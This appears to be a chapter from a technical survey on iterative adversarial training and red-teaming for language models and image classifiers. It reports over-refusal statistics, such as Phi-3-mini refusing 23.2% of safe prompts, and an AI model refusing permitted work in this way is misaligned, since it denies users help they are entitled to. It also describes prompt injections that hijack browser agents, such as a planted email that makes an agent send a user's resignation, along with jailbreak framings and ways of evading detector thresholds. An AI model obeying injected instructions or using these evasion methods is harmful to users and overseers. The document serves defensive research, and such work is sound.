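The learning attacker can also be a team of people. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to train a family of small language models, the smallest of which fits on a smartphone. One team prepared safety data, trained several candidate models and used benchmarks to choose among them. A separate red team attacked the chosen candidates, and its findings determined what data to add before the next round.

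The red team imitated two kinds of adversary. A low-skilled one asked directly for harmful content, sometimes over several turns. An intermediate one disguised requests with simple codes, used published jailbreaks, or began with innocent requests and gradually escalated. PyRIT, an open-source tool, automated much of this work, and people checked its scores.

After several rounds, harmful replies to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. The red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so this isn't a held-out result. Microsoft concluded that a single round of fine-tuning would not have been enough. But the 75% compares the models before and after the whole cycle, so it can't separate the benefit of repeated rounds from the benefit of more safety data.

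The finished models also refused a lot of harmless requests. Phi-3-mini refused 23.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to look harmful, and 75.0% of the unsafe ones. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights did better on both counts, refusing 2.4% of the safe prompts and 81.5% of the unsafe ones. The red team later got a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, to produce harmful content in all four languages they tried by drawing it into role-play over several turns.

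### Alternating attacker and defender phases

MART trains only on successful examples. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, making a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward and less likely to repeat the rest. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to an attacker and a defender in turn.

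For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of eight prompts. The defender answers them, and another model, GPT-4.1, scores the results. GRPO compares each reward $r_g$ with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two of the eight prompts earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The successful prompts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others -0.58, and training shifts the attacker's probabilities accordingly. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the attacker nothing.

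The scoring model rates each answer from 0 to 10 for how closely it addresses the request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

The attacker receives this reward, plus a smaller one for prompts that are coherent and stick to the request. The software trains the attacker for ten steps, then freezes it and trains the defender for ten, and keeps alternating for up to 500 steps in total.

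In its own phase the defender earns $1 - R_{\text{attack}}$ on harmful requests. With nothing else to earn, it could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Half of its training requests are therefore harmless, and on those it earns

$$R_{\text{helpful}} = \frac{a\,d}{100}.$$

A detailed, relevant answer with $a = 9$ and $d = 8$ earns 0.72, while a refusal contains no useful detail and earns about 0. This difference in reward can correct refusals only if the defender sometimes answers, because a group of eight refusals has identical rewards and produces no correction. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not have this problem because their starting model answered nearly all harmless requests, but a developer starting from a build that already refuses too much might have it.

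Early in training, a defender can win too easily because deflecting weak attacks is easier than creating strong ones. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone against GPT-4.1 before pitting it against the defender, Qwen2.5-7B.

The table compares the resulting defenders with two earlier methods. In Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame trains two separate models on preferences between replies. HarmBench and WildGuardTest are collections of harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains both jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of jailbreaks that circulated online. The first four columns of results show attack success rates, and the last two show the share of harmless requests answered.

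| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Answered, WildJailbreak | Answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

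The GRPO defenders became much harder to attack and still answered almost as many XSTest prompts as before. But the helpfulness reward did not fully prevent over-refusal. The defender trained against the larger attacker refused 11.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 0.8% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender, which is plausible, but each row comes from one training run. When they repeated a shorter version of the recipe with three random seeds, attack success on WildJailbreak and on DAN had standard deviations of 5 to 6 points.

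DAN prompts still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the researchers suspect this is because the attacker's prompts lacked variety. By the end of training, it nearly always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker also used documentaries and training courses as pretexts, but these are still fictional or professional framings. GRPO rewards any framing that works and doesn't by itself encourage the attacker to find others.

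### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce this narrowing with different models and measure it round by round. Tava ran the experiment three times, for 12 rounds each, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender.

In each round, the attacker trained twice and then the defender trained once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judged the defender's replies. The attacker trained on the results with GRPO, with success as the only reward. The defender trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Q-resafe also uses. On at most 64 successful attacks per round, it learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful reply it had given. It also trained on another 32 pairs to prefer its original answers to harmless prompts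 over refusals.

After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar content got similar lists. For request $b$ after update $u$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between all pairs of valid prompts. Attack diversity retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_{b} d_b(u)}{\sum_{b} d_b(0)},$$

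where update 0 is the untrained attacker. In the second run the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60 at the last update. Tava decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if retention and its whole 95% interval lay below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective. The criterion also required that the defender refuse at most 5 points more harmless prompts than before.

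Tava applied the criterion every four rounds, using a new set of attacks each time. The last column gives the success rate of the first attack on each request for runs 1, 2 and 3. The untrained attackers had succeeded on 4%, 0% and 0% of requests.

| Round | Retention, run 1 | Retention, run 2 | Retention, run 3 | Success against the frozen defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 42%, 4%, 35% |
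| 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Retention declined unevenly. It initially rose to 1.41 in the first run and 1.66 in the second, so early training made the attacks more varied. Later, retention in the first run fell to 0.66 at update 16, recovered to 0.83 at update 18 and fell again. A developer who checked only once could have misjudged the trend.

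Some of the decline reflects longer prompts, whose embeddings tend to be more similar. In two runs the prompts roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, retention at round 12 was 0.68 to 0.72. The intervals all stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the attacks probably did become more similar, though perhaps by less than a quarter.

Retention also measures only how similar the prompts for one request are, so two attackers can have similar retention even if one uses a much wider range of strategies. The first and third runs ended with almost the same retention. By the last update, 79% of successful training attacks in the first run used a hypothetical or fictional framing, while in the third run the largest category accounted for only 32% and three others for between 17% and 30% each.

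Tava reports gains in attack success only against a frozen defender, Phi-4-mini as it was before any training. These gains show that the attacker improved, but not whether the defender did. The training records give success rates against the current defender, which included every update so far. On the same 96 requests, the attacker's median success rate rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three, even though the defender had been through 12 rounds of hardening by the end.

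The defender probably learned something from training, but more slowly than the attacker. The final attackers succeeded on 58 to 85% of first attempts against the frozen defender, even though those requests were new to them, but on only about 40% against the updated one. The attacker may have learned faster because it had two updates per round, with up to 512 examples in each. Running the final attacker's prompts on both versions of the defender would directly test whether training made it stronger.

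The three runs also don't show why the attacks narrowed. Tava tested one training recipe and ran no comparison with a frozen defender, so the attacks might have narrowed just as much without a learning opponent. All three runs used the same 26 evaluation requests, so their close agreement is weak evidence about other requests. Tava had set aside 380 further requests for a final test but never used them. The experiment did not test what matters most to a developer, which is whether a defender trained on narrow attacks resists less than one trained on varied attacks.

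Tava decided to stop the runs partly because of the budget, and only after seeing that all three intervals had dropped below 0.75 at update 22. The runs then finished round 12 and passed the check. Stopping when the results look right makes them seem more certain than they are, so Tava describes the intervals as nominal.

### OpenAI's cycle for a browser agent

OpenAI has used a similar cycle on a commercial product, the ChatGPT Atlas web browser, which had an AI agent that could read pages, click and type for the user. Its main weakness was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find such attacks.

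The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again several times before submitting a final version. This gives the internal attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently work and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

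OpenAI disclosed that its attacker had found a new class of attacks and that it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It did not report success rates before or after retraining, the number of rounds, or the effect on harmless tasks. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether the measures had reduced successful injections, according to Tech Digest. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), argues that red-teaming catches obvious failures but does not fix the underlying problem, which is that the agent has no clear limits on whose instructions it follows.

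OpenAI itself has since put more weight on such limits. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends designing agents so that a successful attack can do little harm. For example, when the agent in Atlas was about to send information from the conversation to a third party, Atlas asked for confirmation or blocked the action.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker trained alongside many different defenders. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task. In a replica of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. After this training, the success rate of one type of injection fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10%, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI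 reports no loss of general ability and no increase in over-refusal.

That last test used new scenarios but the same attacker, GPT-Red, which had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. The 0.05% is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker that keeps learning against it. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods and added new rounds with its latest internal attackers.

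In January 2026, the month after the Atlas update, the security firm Zenity reported to OpenAI that a web page with hidden instructions in Hebrew could still make the agent message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the filters had been checking for threats in English, but Atlas was the best protected of the AI browsers Zenity tested. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports that OpenAI strengthened the protections, carried them over to the ChatGPT app and scheduled Atlas for retirement in August 2026.

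### Running the cycle on a compressed build

These cycles mostly train full-precision models. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, and OpenAI doesn't mention the precision of its models. With image classifiers, attacking the compressed network throughout training is already normal, as in HYDRA and FlyingBird. To do the same with a language model, a developer would have to change where the attacks run, what the defender's training updates, and when testing takes place. Let $\theta_t$ be the trainable weights in round $t$, $C$ the compression with its current settings, and $B_t$ the build. One round is then

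$$B_t = C(\theta_t) \;\rightarrow\; \text{attack } B_t \;\rightarrow\; \text{train } \theta_t \text{ to get } \theta_{t+1} \;\rightarrow\; B_{t+1} = C(\theta_{t+1}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{test } B_{t+1}.$$

Running the attacks on the build is the easy part, because the attackers in MART and in the GRPO experiments need only the target's replies. They can query the build in the software that users will run, and zero gradients don't affect them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14-billion-weight attacker, trained for single-turn attacks on GPT-4.1, succeeded on 61 to 78% of requests against three models it hadn't been trained against. An attacker trained against the original model should therefore be a good starting point for attacking its builds, but it has to keep learning on the build to find the failures that compression added.

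Training the defender is harder, because a build stores its weights as integers, which can't change by small amounts. Suppose the build rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and safety training moves a weight in the full-precision copy from 0.234 to 0.240. Both values round to 0.2, so the build doesn't change. A move from 0.248 to 0.252 changes the build's weight by 0.1, 25 times as much as intended. Refusals learned at full precision can therefore disappear in the new build. Quantization-aware training reduces this risk, because it computes the loss with the rounded weights.

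Alternatively, the developer can freeze the quantized weights and train an adapter, a pair of thin 16-bit matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Both GRPO experiments trained their defenders this way. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter, the size Tava used, adds only 0.125 bits per weight. If the developer ships the adapter separately, users run exactly the model that was trained. Merging the adapter into the weights and rounding again saves the extra space but creates a new, untested build.

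Merging an adapter into a pruned model would fill in the weights that pruning removed, because the product of the adapter's two matrices normally has no zeros. The developer has to apply the pruning mask to the product as well, or train only the surviving weights.

Rebuilding also makes progress harder to measure. In Kaya's experiments, random changes the size of 4-bit rounding errors moved one model's compliance with jailbreaks by as much as 7 points. MART's last round improved its SafeEval score by about 1 point. A gain that small between two builds could easily come from the new rounding errors. As a control, a developer can train another copy for the same number of steps on harmless data alone, compress it with the same settings and attack it in the same way. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

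## Why a hardened model may resist only the attacks it was trained on

Repeated hardening can overfit a model to the training examples, to the algorithm that generated the attacks, or to that algorithm's family of attacks. The training attacks rarely succeed in any of these cases, but each case takes a different test to detect.

| What the model has fitted | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The training examples | The same attack on new images or requests |
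| One attack algorithm | A different algorithm under the same limits |
| One family of attacks | A different kind of change, such as a mask over part of an image, or a reworded request instead of an added string |

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can fit its training images so closely that robust accuracy on new images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD with a maximum change of 8/255. They first cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the data. Just after that cut, the classifier classified 56.8% of attacked test images correctly. By the end of training this had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling.

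Other datasets showed the same pattern. Robust error rose by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the final figure also fluctuated widely. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly didn't prevent the rise and made the best result worse.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer saves copies of the model during training, measures each copy's robust error on validation images kept out of training, and keeps the copy with the lowest error. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training reached 43.2% robust error. This was about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that many researchers regarded as a large improvement. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress between methods had come from the choice of when to stop training. Rice and colleagues chose their own stopping points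 using the test images, which biases their best error figures slightly downward.

A developer who compresses the last saved copy of an adversarially trained model may start with one that scores several points below the best copy. Adversarial fine-tuning of the compressed build can also overfit, so the developer should check validation accuracy during that stage too.

### More training images

Early stopping limits the damage, but a larger training set can remove most of it. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images to the training data from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They kept the number of training steps the same and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

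| Generated images | Best copy | End of training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | -9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | -6.86 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | -5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | -0.80 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | -0.02 |

With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting practically disappeared, and the best copy was about 8 points more robust than without them. Longer training then helped again. With 20 million images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Image quality mattered too, as robust accuracy with a million images fell from 63.35% to 57.78% when the generator made cruder ones in 5 steps instead of 20.

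The gains also depended on the size of the network. In Wang and colleagues' longest runs with 50 million images, a larger network reached 70.69% and a smaller one 67.17%. They think the smaller network lacked the capacity to use all the data. If so, a heavily compressed network would probably gain less from extra images, but they didn't test one.

With very few examples, adversarial training can even be worse than ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier whose inputs contain one informative number and many noisy ones. The informative number is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the attack shifts it towards the wrong class. If there are fewer training examples than input numbers, training against shifts of size $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ gives a robust error of

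$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r/2 - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}}{\tilde{\varphi}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tilde{\varphi}$ depends on the noise, the sample and the attack at test time. With $r = 12$ and $\tilde{\varphi} = 6$, the error is 16% after ordinary training and 31% after training against shifts of 3. The attack weakens the useful signal in the training examples but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier relies more on noise that happens to separate those few examples.

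Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack covered a 2-by-2 patch of the image. With more images, adversarial training helped again. Their result applies to attacks that visibly hide part of the object, rather than the usual small changes to every pixel. A developer who retrains on a few masked images from the latest round should still compare the result with ordinary training.

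### Does pruning reduce robust overfitting?

A network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorize its training images, so pruning might reduce robust overfitting. *Sparsity Winning Twice*, which introduced FlyingBird, tested this idea. It also introduced Robust Bird, a method that starts with ordinary training and checks after each pass through the training data which weights magnitude pruning would keep. Once that set stops changing, Robust Bird prunes the network and starts adversarial training.

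The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Each small dense network is unpruned and has as many weights as the pruned networks at the stated sparsity.

| Network | Sparsity | Best | End of training | Drop (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 | 38.82 |
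| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.18% | 46.10% | 4.08 | 23.37 |
| FlyingBird | 80% | 51.62% | 46.37% | 5.25 | 28.90 |
| Small dense | (80%) | 49.04% | 44.18% | 4.86 | 21.68 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 2.53 | 16.62 |
| FlyingBird | 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 2.87 | 20.07 |
| Small dense | (90%) | 46.81% | 45.48% | 1.33 | 13.86 |

Pruning clearly narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but mostly because the networks did worse on the training images. The size of the gap suggests that it was measured at the end of training. If so, robust accuracy on training images was about 82.4% for the full network and about 69.5% for Robust Bird at 80% sparsity, a drop of about 13 points, while test accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

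Pruning adds almost no robustness for a developer who already uses early stopping. The best copy of the full network had 51.10% robust accuracy, compared with 51.62% for FlyingBird at 80% sparsity and 50.97% at 90%. Pruning did save a lot of computation. The small dense networks overfitted little but were the least robust, so it matters which connections a network keeps as well as how many.

Pruning didn't always reduce overfitting either. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, Robust Bird narrowed the gap from 63.18 to 48.19 points, but robust accuracy fell by 5.98 points during training, compared with 4.70 for the full network. A variant called FlyingBird+ reduced the drop in all five combinations of network and dataset in the main results. It retunes sparsity during training, pruning more when the gap has grown in most of the last five passes and restoring more connections when validation loss stalls.

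Later work is more about robustness than overfitting. Piras and colleagues found FlyingBird among the most robust methods in their benchmark, but robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much a network overfitted. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), networks with 80% of their weights removed did better than full networks at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. But the pruned networks were trained with a method designed for unfamiliar types of image and the full ones in the ordinary way, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reviews mixed results, including a study in which sparsity helped only up to a threshold.

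The pruning results on robust overfitting may not apply to quantization, because rounding the weights doesn't change how many there are.

### Training on one-step attacks

In robust overfitting, the model fails on new images under the attack the developer trained with. Training with a one-step attack, which computes a single gradient and changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, can cause a different failure. Accuracy under the training attack stays high, but accuracy under a multi-step attack collapses.

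Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss at the attack's end point, but may not lower it for smaller changes along the way. Suppose that only one pixel matters and it can change by at most 8. After training, the loss could be 0.1 when the pixel doesn't change, 3 when it changes by 4, and 0.1 when it changes by 8. The one-step attack changes the pixel by 8 at once, so it misses the peak and ends at a loss of 0.1. An attack with steps of 2 reaches the peak at its second step.

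A model trained with one-step attacks can keep improving against those attacks while becoming easy to fool with multi-step ones. According to Rice and colleagues, an earlier study of one-step training named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". They treat it as separate from robust overfitting, which can also affect one-step training. Early stopping prevents catastrophic overfitting only if the validation attack takes several steps, so a developer who trains with one-step attacks should run multi-step PGD on a small validation set throughout training.

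Compression adds another way to train against a useless attack: if gradient masking stops PGD from changing the images, adversarial training becomes ordinary training.

### From one family of jailbreaks to another

Language models give attackers many more kinds of change to choose from. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well protection against one kind carries over to others. They used AlphaSteer, an existing defence that shifts a model's activations towards refusal while it runs, and trained it on a growing set of attacks against a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. The table gives StrongReject scores, which rate how specific and harmful the replies are. TAP works much like PAIR, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz use long templates.

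| Attacks used in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3% | 74.7% | 51.3% | 62.9% | 65.5% | 40.6% |
| GCG | 8.8% | 35.8% | 27.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 37.5% | 38.4% | 16.7% |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 35.7% | 36.7% | 16.4% |
| All six | 8.2% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

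Training on GCG alone did give some protection against PAIR, lowering the PAIR score from 62.9% to 38.5%. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz lowered it by only another 3 points, and it fell to 7.8% only when PAIR itself was added to the training set. TAP and few-shot prompts were added at the same time as PAIR, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on PAIR would have protected the model against its close relative TAP.

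### Defences that adaptive attackers broke

All the attacks in that table existed before the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model proposing changes, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and didn't limit its computation. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

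Three of the 12 had trained a model on existing attacks:

- MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had reported 2% attack success on a fixed benchmark. An adaptive search reached 96% in the same setting.
- StruQ, also designed for prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tested with their reinforcement learning attacker.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to derail its own harmful replies, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests.

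The last result shows that a collection of older attacks can reveal little about how strong a defence is. When Chen and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers on three models with their six attack families, its average StrongReject scores were between 3.9% and 5.7%. The setups differ, but a developer who saw only those scores would have considered the defence strong.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failures with early adversarial training for images, where training on precomputed or weak attacks also didn't generalize. They think only training that optimizes new attacks as it runs has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it used. Their experiments prove that successful attacks exist but don't measure how much effort an ordinary attacker would need, so a broken defence may still stop people who only copy old jailbreaks.

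### Defences that held up better

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, report a defence that did much better against an adaptive attacker. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches a model to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain one. The software runs the plain request $p$ through a frozen copy of the original and the disguised version $p'$ through the model in training, then minimizes

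$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \left\lVert h_{\theta}(p')[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p)[\ell,t] \right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the frozen weights. The sum covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, usually about six formatting tokens just before the reply. A related method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to reproduce the original model's whole reply to the plain request, including its reasoning.

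The researchers trained a new attacker with GRPO against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each of 100 requests, the 15 it had trained on and 85 new ones, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. Each pair of figures in the table gives the attack success rate with fixed jailbreaks first, then with the adaptive attacker.

| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
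| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 18.4% → 30% | 0.0% → 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 0.0% → 15.3% | 1.0% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 1% | 4.5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 51.0% → 36% | 2.4% → 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 14.3% → 57% | 11.2% → 33% |

On Qwen3-8B the adaptive attacker succeeded on none of the requests, and the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate was only 4%. This is strong evidence that not every trained defence fails as soon as the attacker adapts. On Gemma, however, the attacker still succeeded on a third of the requests.

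The attacker may also have been too weak to find every attack that works. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it did worse than the fixed jailbreaks (36% compared with 51%), even though it had 40 attempts per request. A better attacker would have done at least as well by reusing the fixed prompts. The attacker was trained only briefly, with 45 updates and about 1,800 attempts per defended model.

Shah and colleagues gave their attacker far more practice when they tested ACT against prompt injection, with 1,200 updates and about 19,200 attempts. Fixed attacks succeeded against the ACT-trained Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against the BCT version and 96.3% against the undefended model. The tasks and attackers differ in other ways too, so practice may not explain the gap between the jailbreak and injection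 results. Still, it would be worth giving the jailbreak attacker the same amount of practice before relying on the 0%. The researchers note that they didn't test attackers who can compute gradients. The jailbreak defence also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 80.3% to 75.0%.

Chen and colleagues did test an attacker with gradients. Their defence needs no jailbreak prompts for training because it imitates the effect of a jailbreak inside the model. A small network assigns a score $f$ to each activation, with higher scores for activations that lead to refusal. When the model runs, the software moves each activation uphill in several steps:

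$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla f\left(h^{(k)}\right).$$

Training alternates between two steps. The software first looks for directions that move the activations of a refused request to states where the slope of $f$ is too weak to restore refusal. It then makes $f$ steeper around those states and nearly flat around harmless prompts.

On the Mistral model, the defence lowered the StrongReject score under ordinary GCG from 63.3% to 7.1%. An attacker who optimized against the defended model raised it to 12.6%, and one who also looked for places where the steering was weak raised it to 15.5%, more than double the score under ordinary GCG but still far below the undefended level. These results cover only one model and one type of attack. The defence also raised the refusal rate for harmless borderline questions from 1.7% to 20.7%.

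These experiments show whether resistance to one attack carries over to another. None of them compares a language model with its compressed version, so they don't show whether that resistance remains after quantization or pruning.

### One complete repair: JBShield

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) carried out a full round of repair on a jailbreak detector. JBShield checks a model's activations for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its designers had reported 0% attack success on Llama-3-8B, even against some versions of GCG adapted to the detector.

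Derya and Sunar designed a stronger version of GCG that weakened refusal and kept the harmfulness signal below JBShield's threshold. The jailbreak signal stayed high, but JBShield needed both signals to detect an attack. The best configuration had a reported success rate of 53.4%. That figure matches 47 successes among the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate, so the rate over all 100 requests was 47%.

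They then tried retuning. Recalibrating JBShield with between 10 and 50 prompts of each type left the success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%, so the weakness didn't come from an unlucky calibration sample. They concluded that the detector's design was at fault. (Varying the number of prompts is not the same as adding the successful attacks to the calibration data, which might have helped.)

The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), compares a prompt's activations with a direction linked to refusal at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers. RTV measures how far they lie from the typical values for harmless prompts ($d_+$) and for plain harmful ones ($d_-$), allowing for the normal spread of each group, and flags the prompt if

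$$\min\left(d_+,\, d_-\right) > T.$$

A jailbreak should resemble neither group. Plain harmful requests can pass because the model refuses them anyway. Derya and Sunar set $T$ so that about 5% of ordinary prompts would trigger a false alarm.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, and 133 of them when false alarms were limited to 1%. Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying that attack, so the result confirms that the repair works against it but isn't a held-out test. RTV was also tested on nine older attacks, with 50 prompts each. It matched or beat JBShield on six and did worse on three, with detection falling from 98% to 88% for GCG, from 97% to 72% for AutoDAN and from 77% to 58% for PAIR. JBShield had an advantage because it calibrates on examples of each attack, while RTV uses none. Even so, a developer who retested only the attack that prompted the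 repair would have missed these three regressions.

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This is a much better result than JBShield's, but there are reasons to doubt that 7% is close to the limit:

- In a pilot, they tried five weights for the part of the attack meant to evade RTV, and the smallest worked best. They didn't try smaller ones.
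- The published formula for that part rewards prompts for moving away from the harmless group if the search minimizes it, as GCG normally does. The text describes the opposite aim. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack was working against itself.
- PAIR prompts passed RTV 42% of the time without any adaptation. Some of them may still have met with a refusal, but the 7% clearly doesn't cover this route.

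No one outside the team took part in these tests, which all used one model. An independent attacker starting from PAIR would be a harder test than another version of GCG.

### What resistance to one attacker can prove

Several conditions make it more likely that resistance will carry over to a new attack. Variety in training is one. Chen and colleagues tried a version of their method in which every simulated jailbreak aimed at the same fixed opening to the reply. To compare simulated activations with real ones, they calculated

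$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert P_a h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2},$$

where $P_a$ keeps only the ten main directions in which the activations from attack family $a$ vary. The fixed opening covered a few families well and then stopped improving, and the resulting defence was weaker. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as proof that coverage causes robustness. It does suggest that an attacker whose prompts become more alike, as in Tava's runs, will give the defender less useful training.

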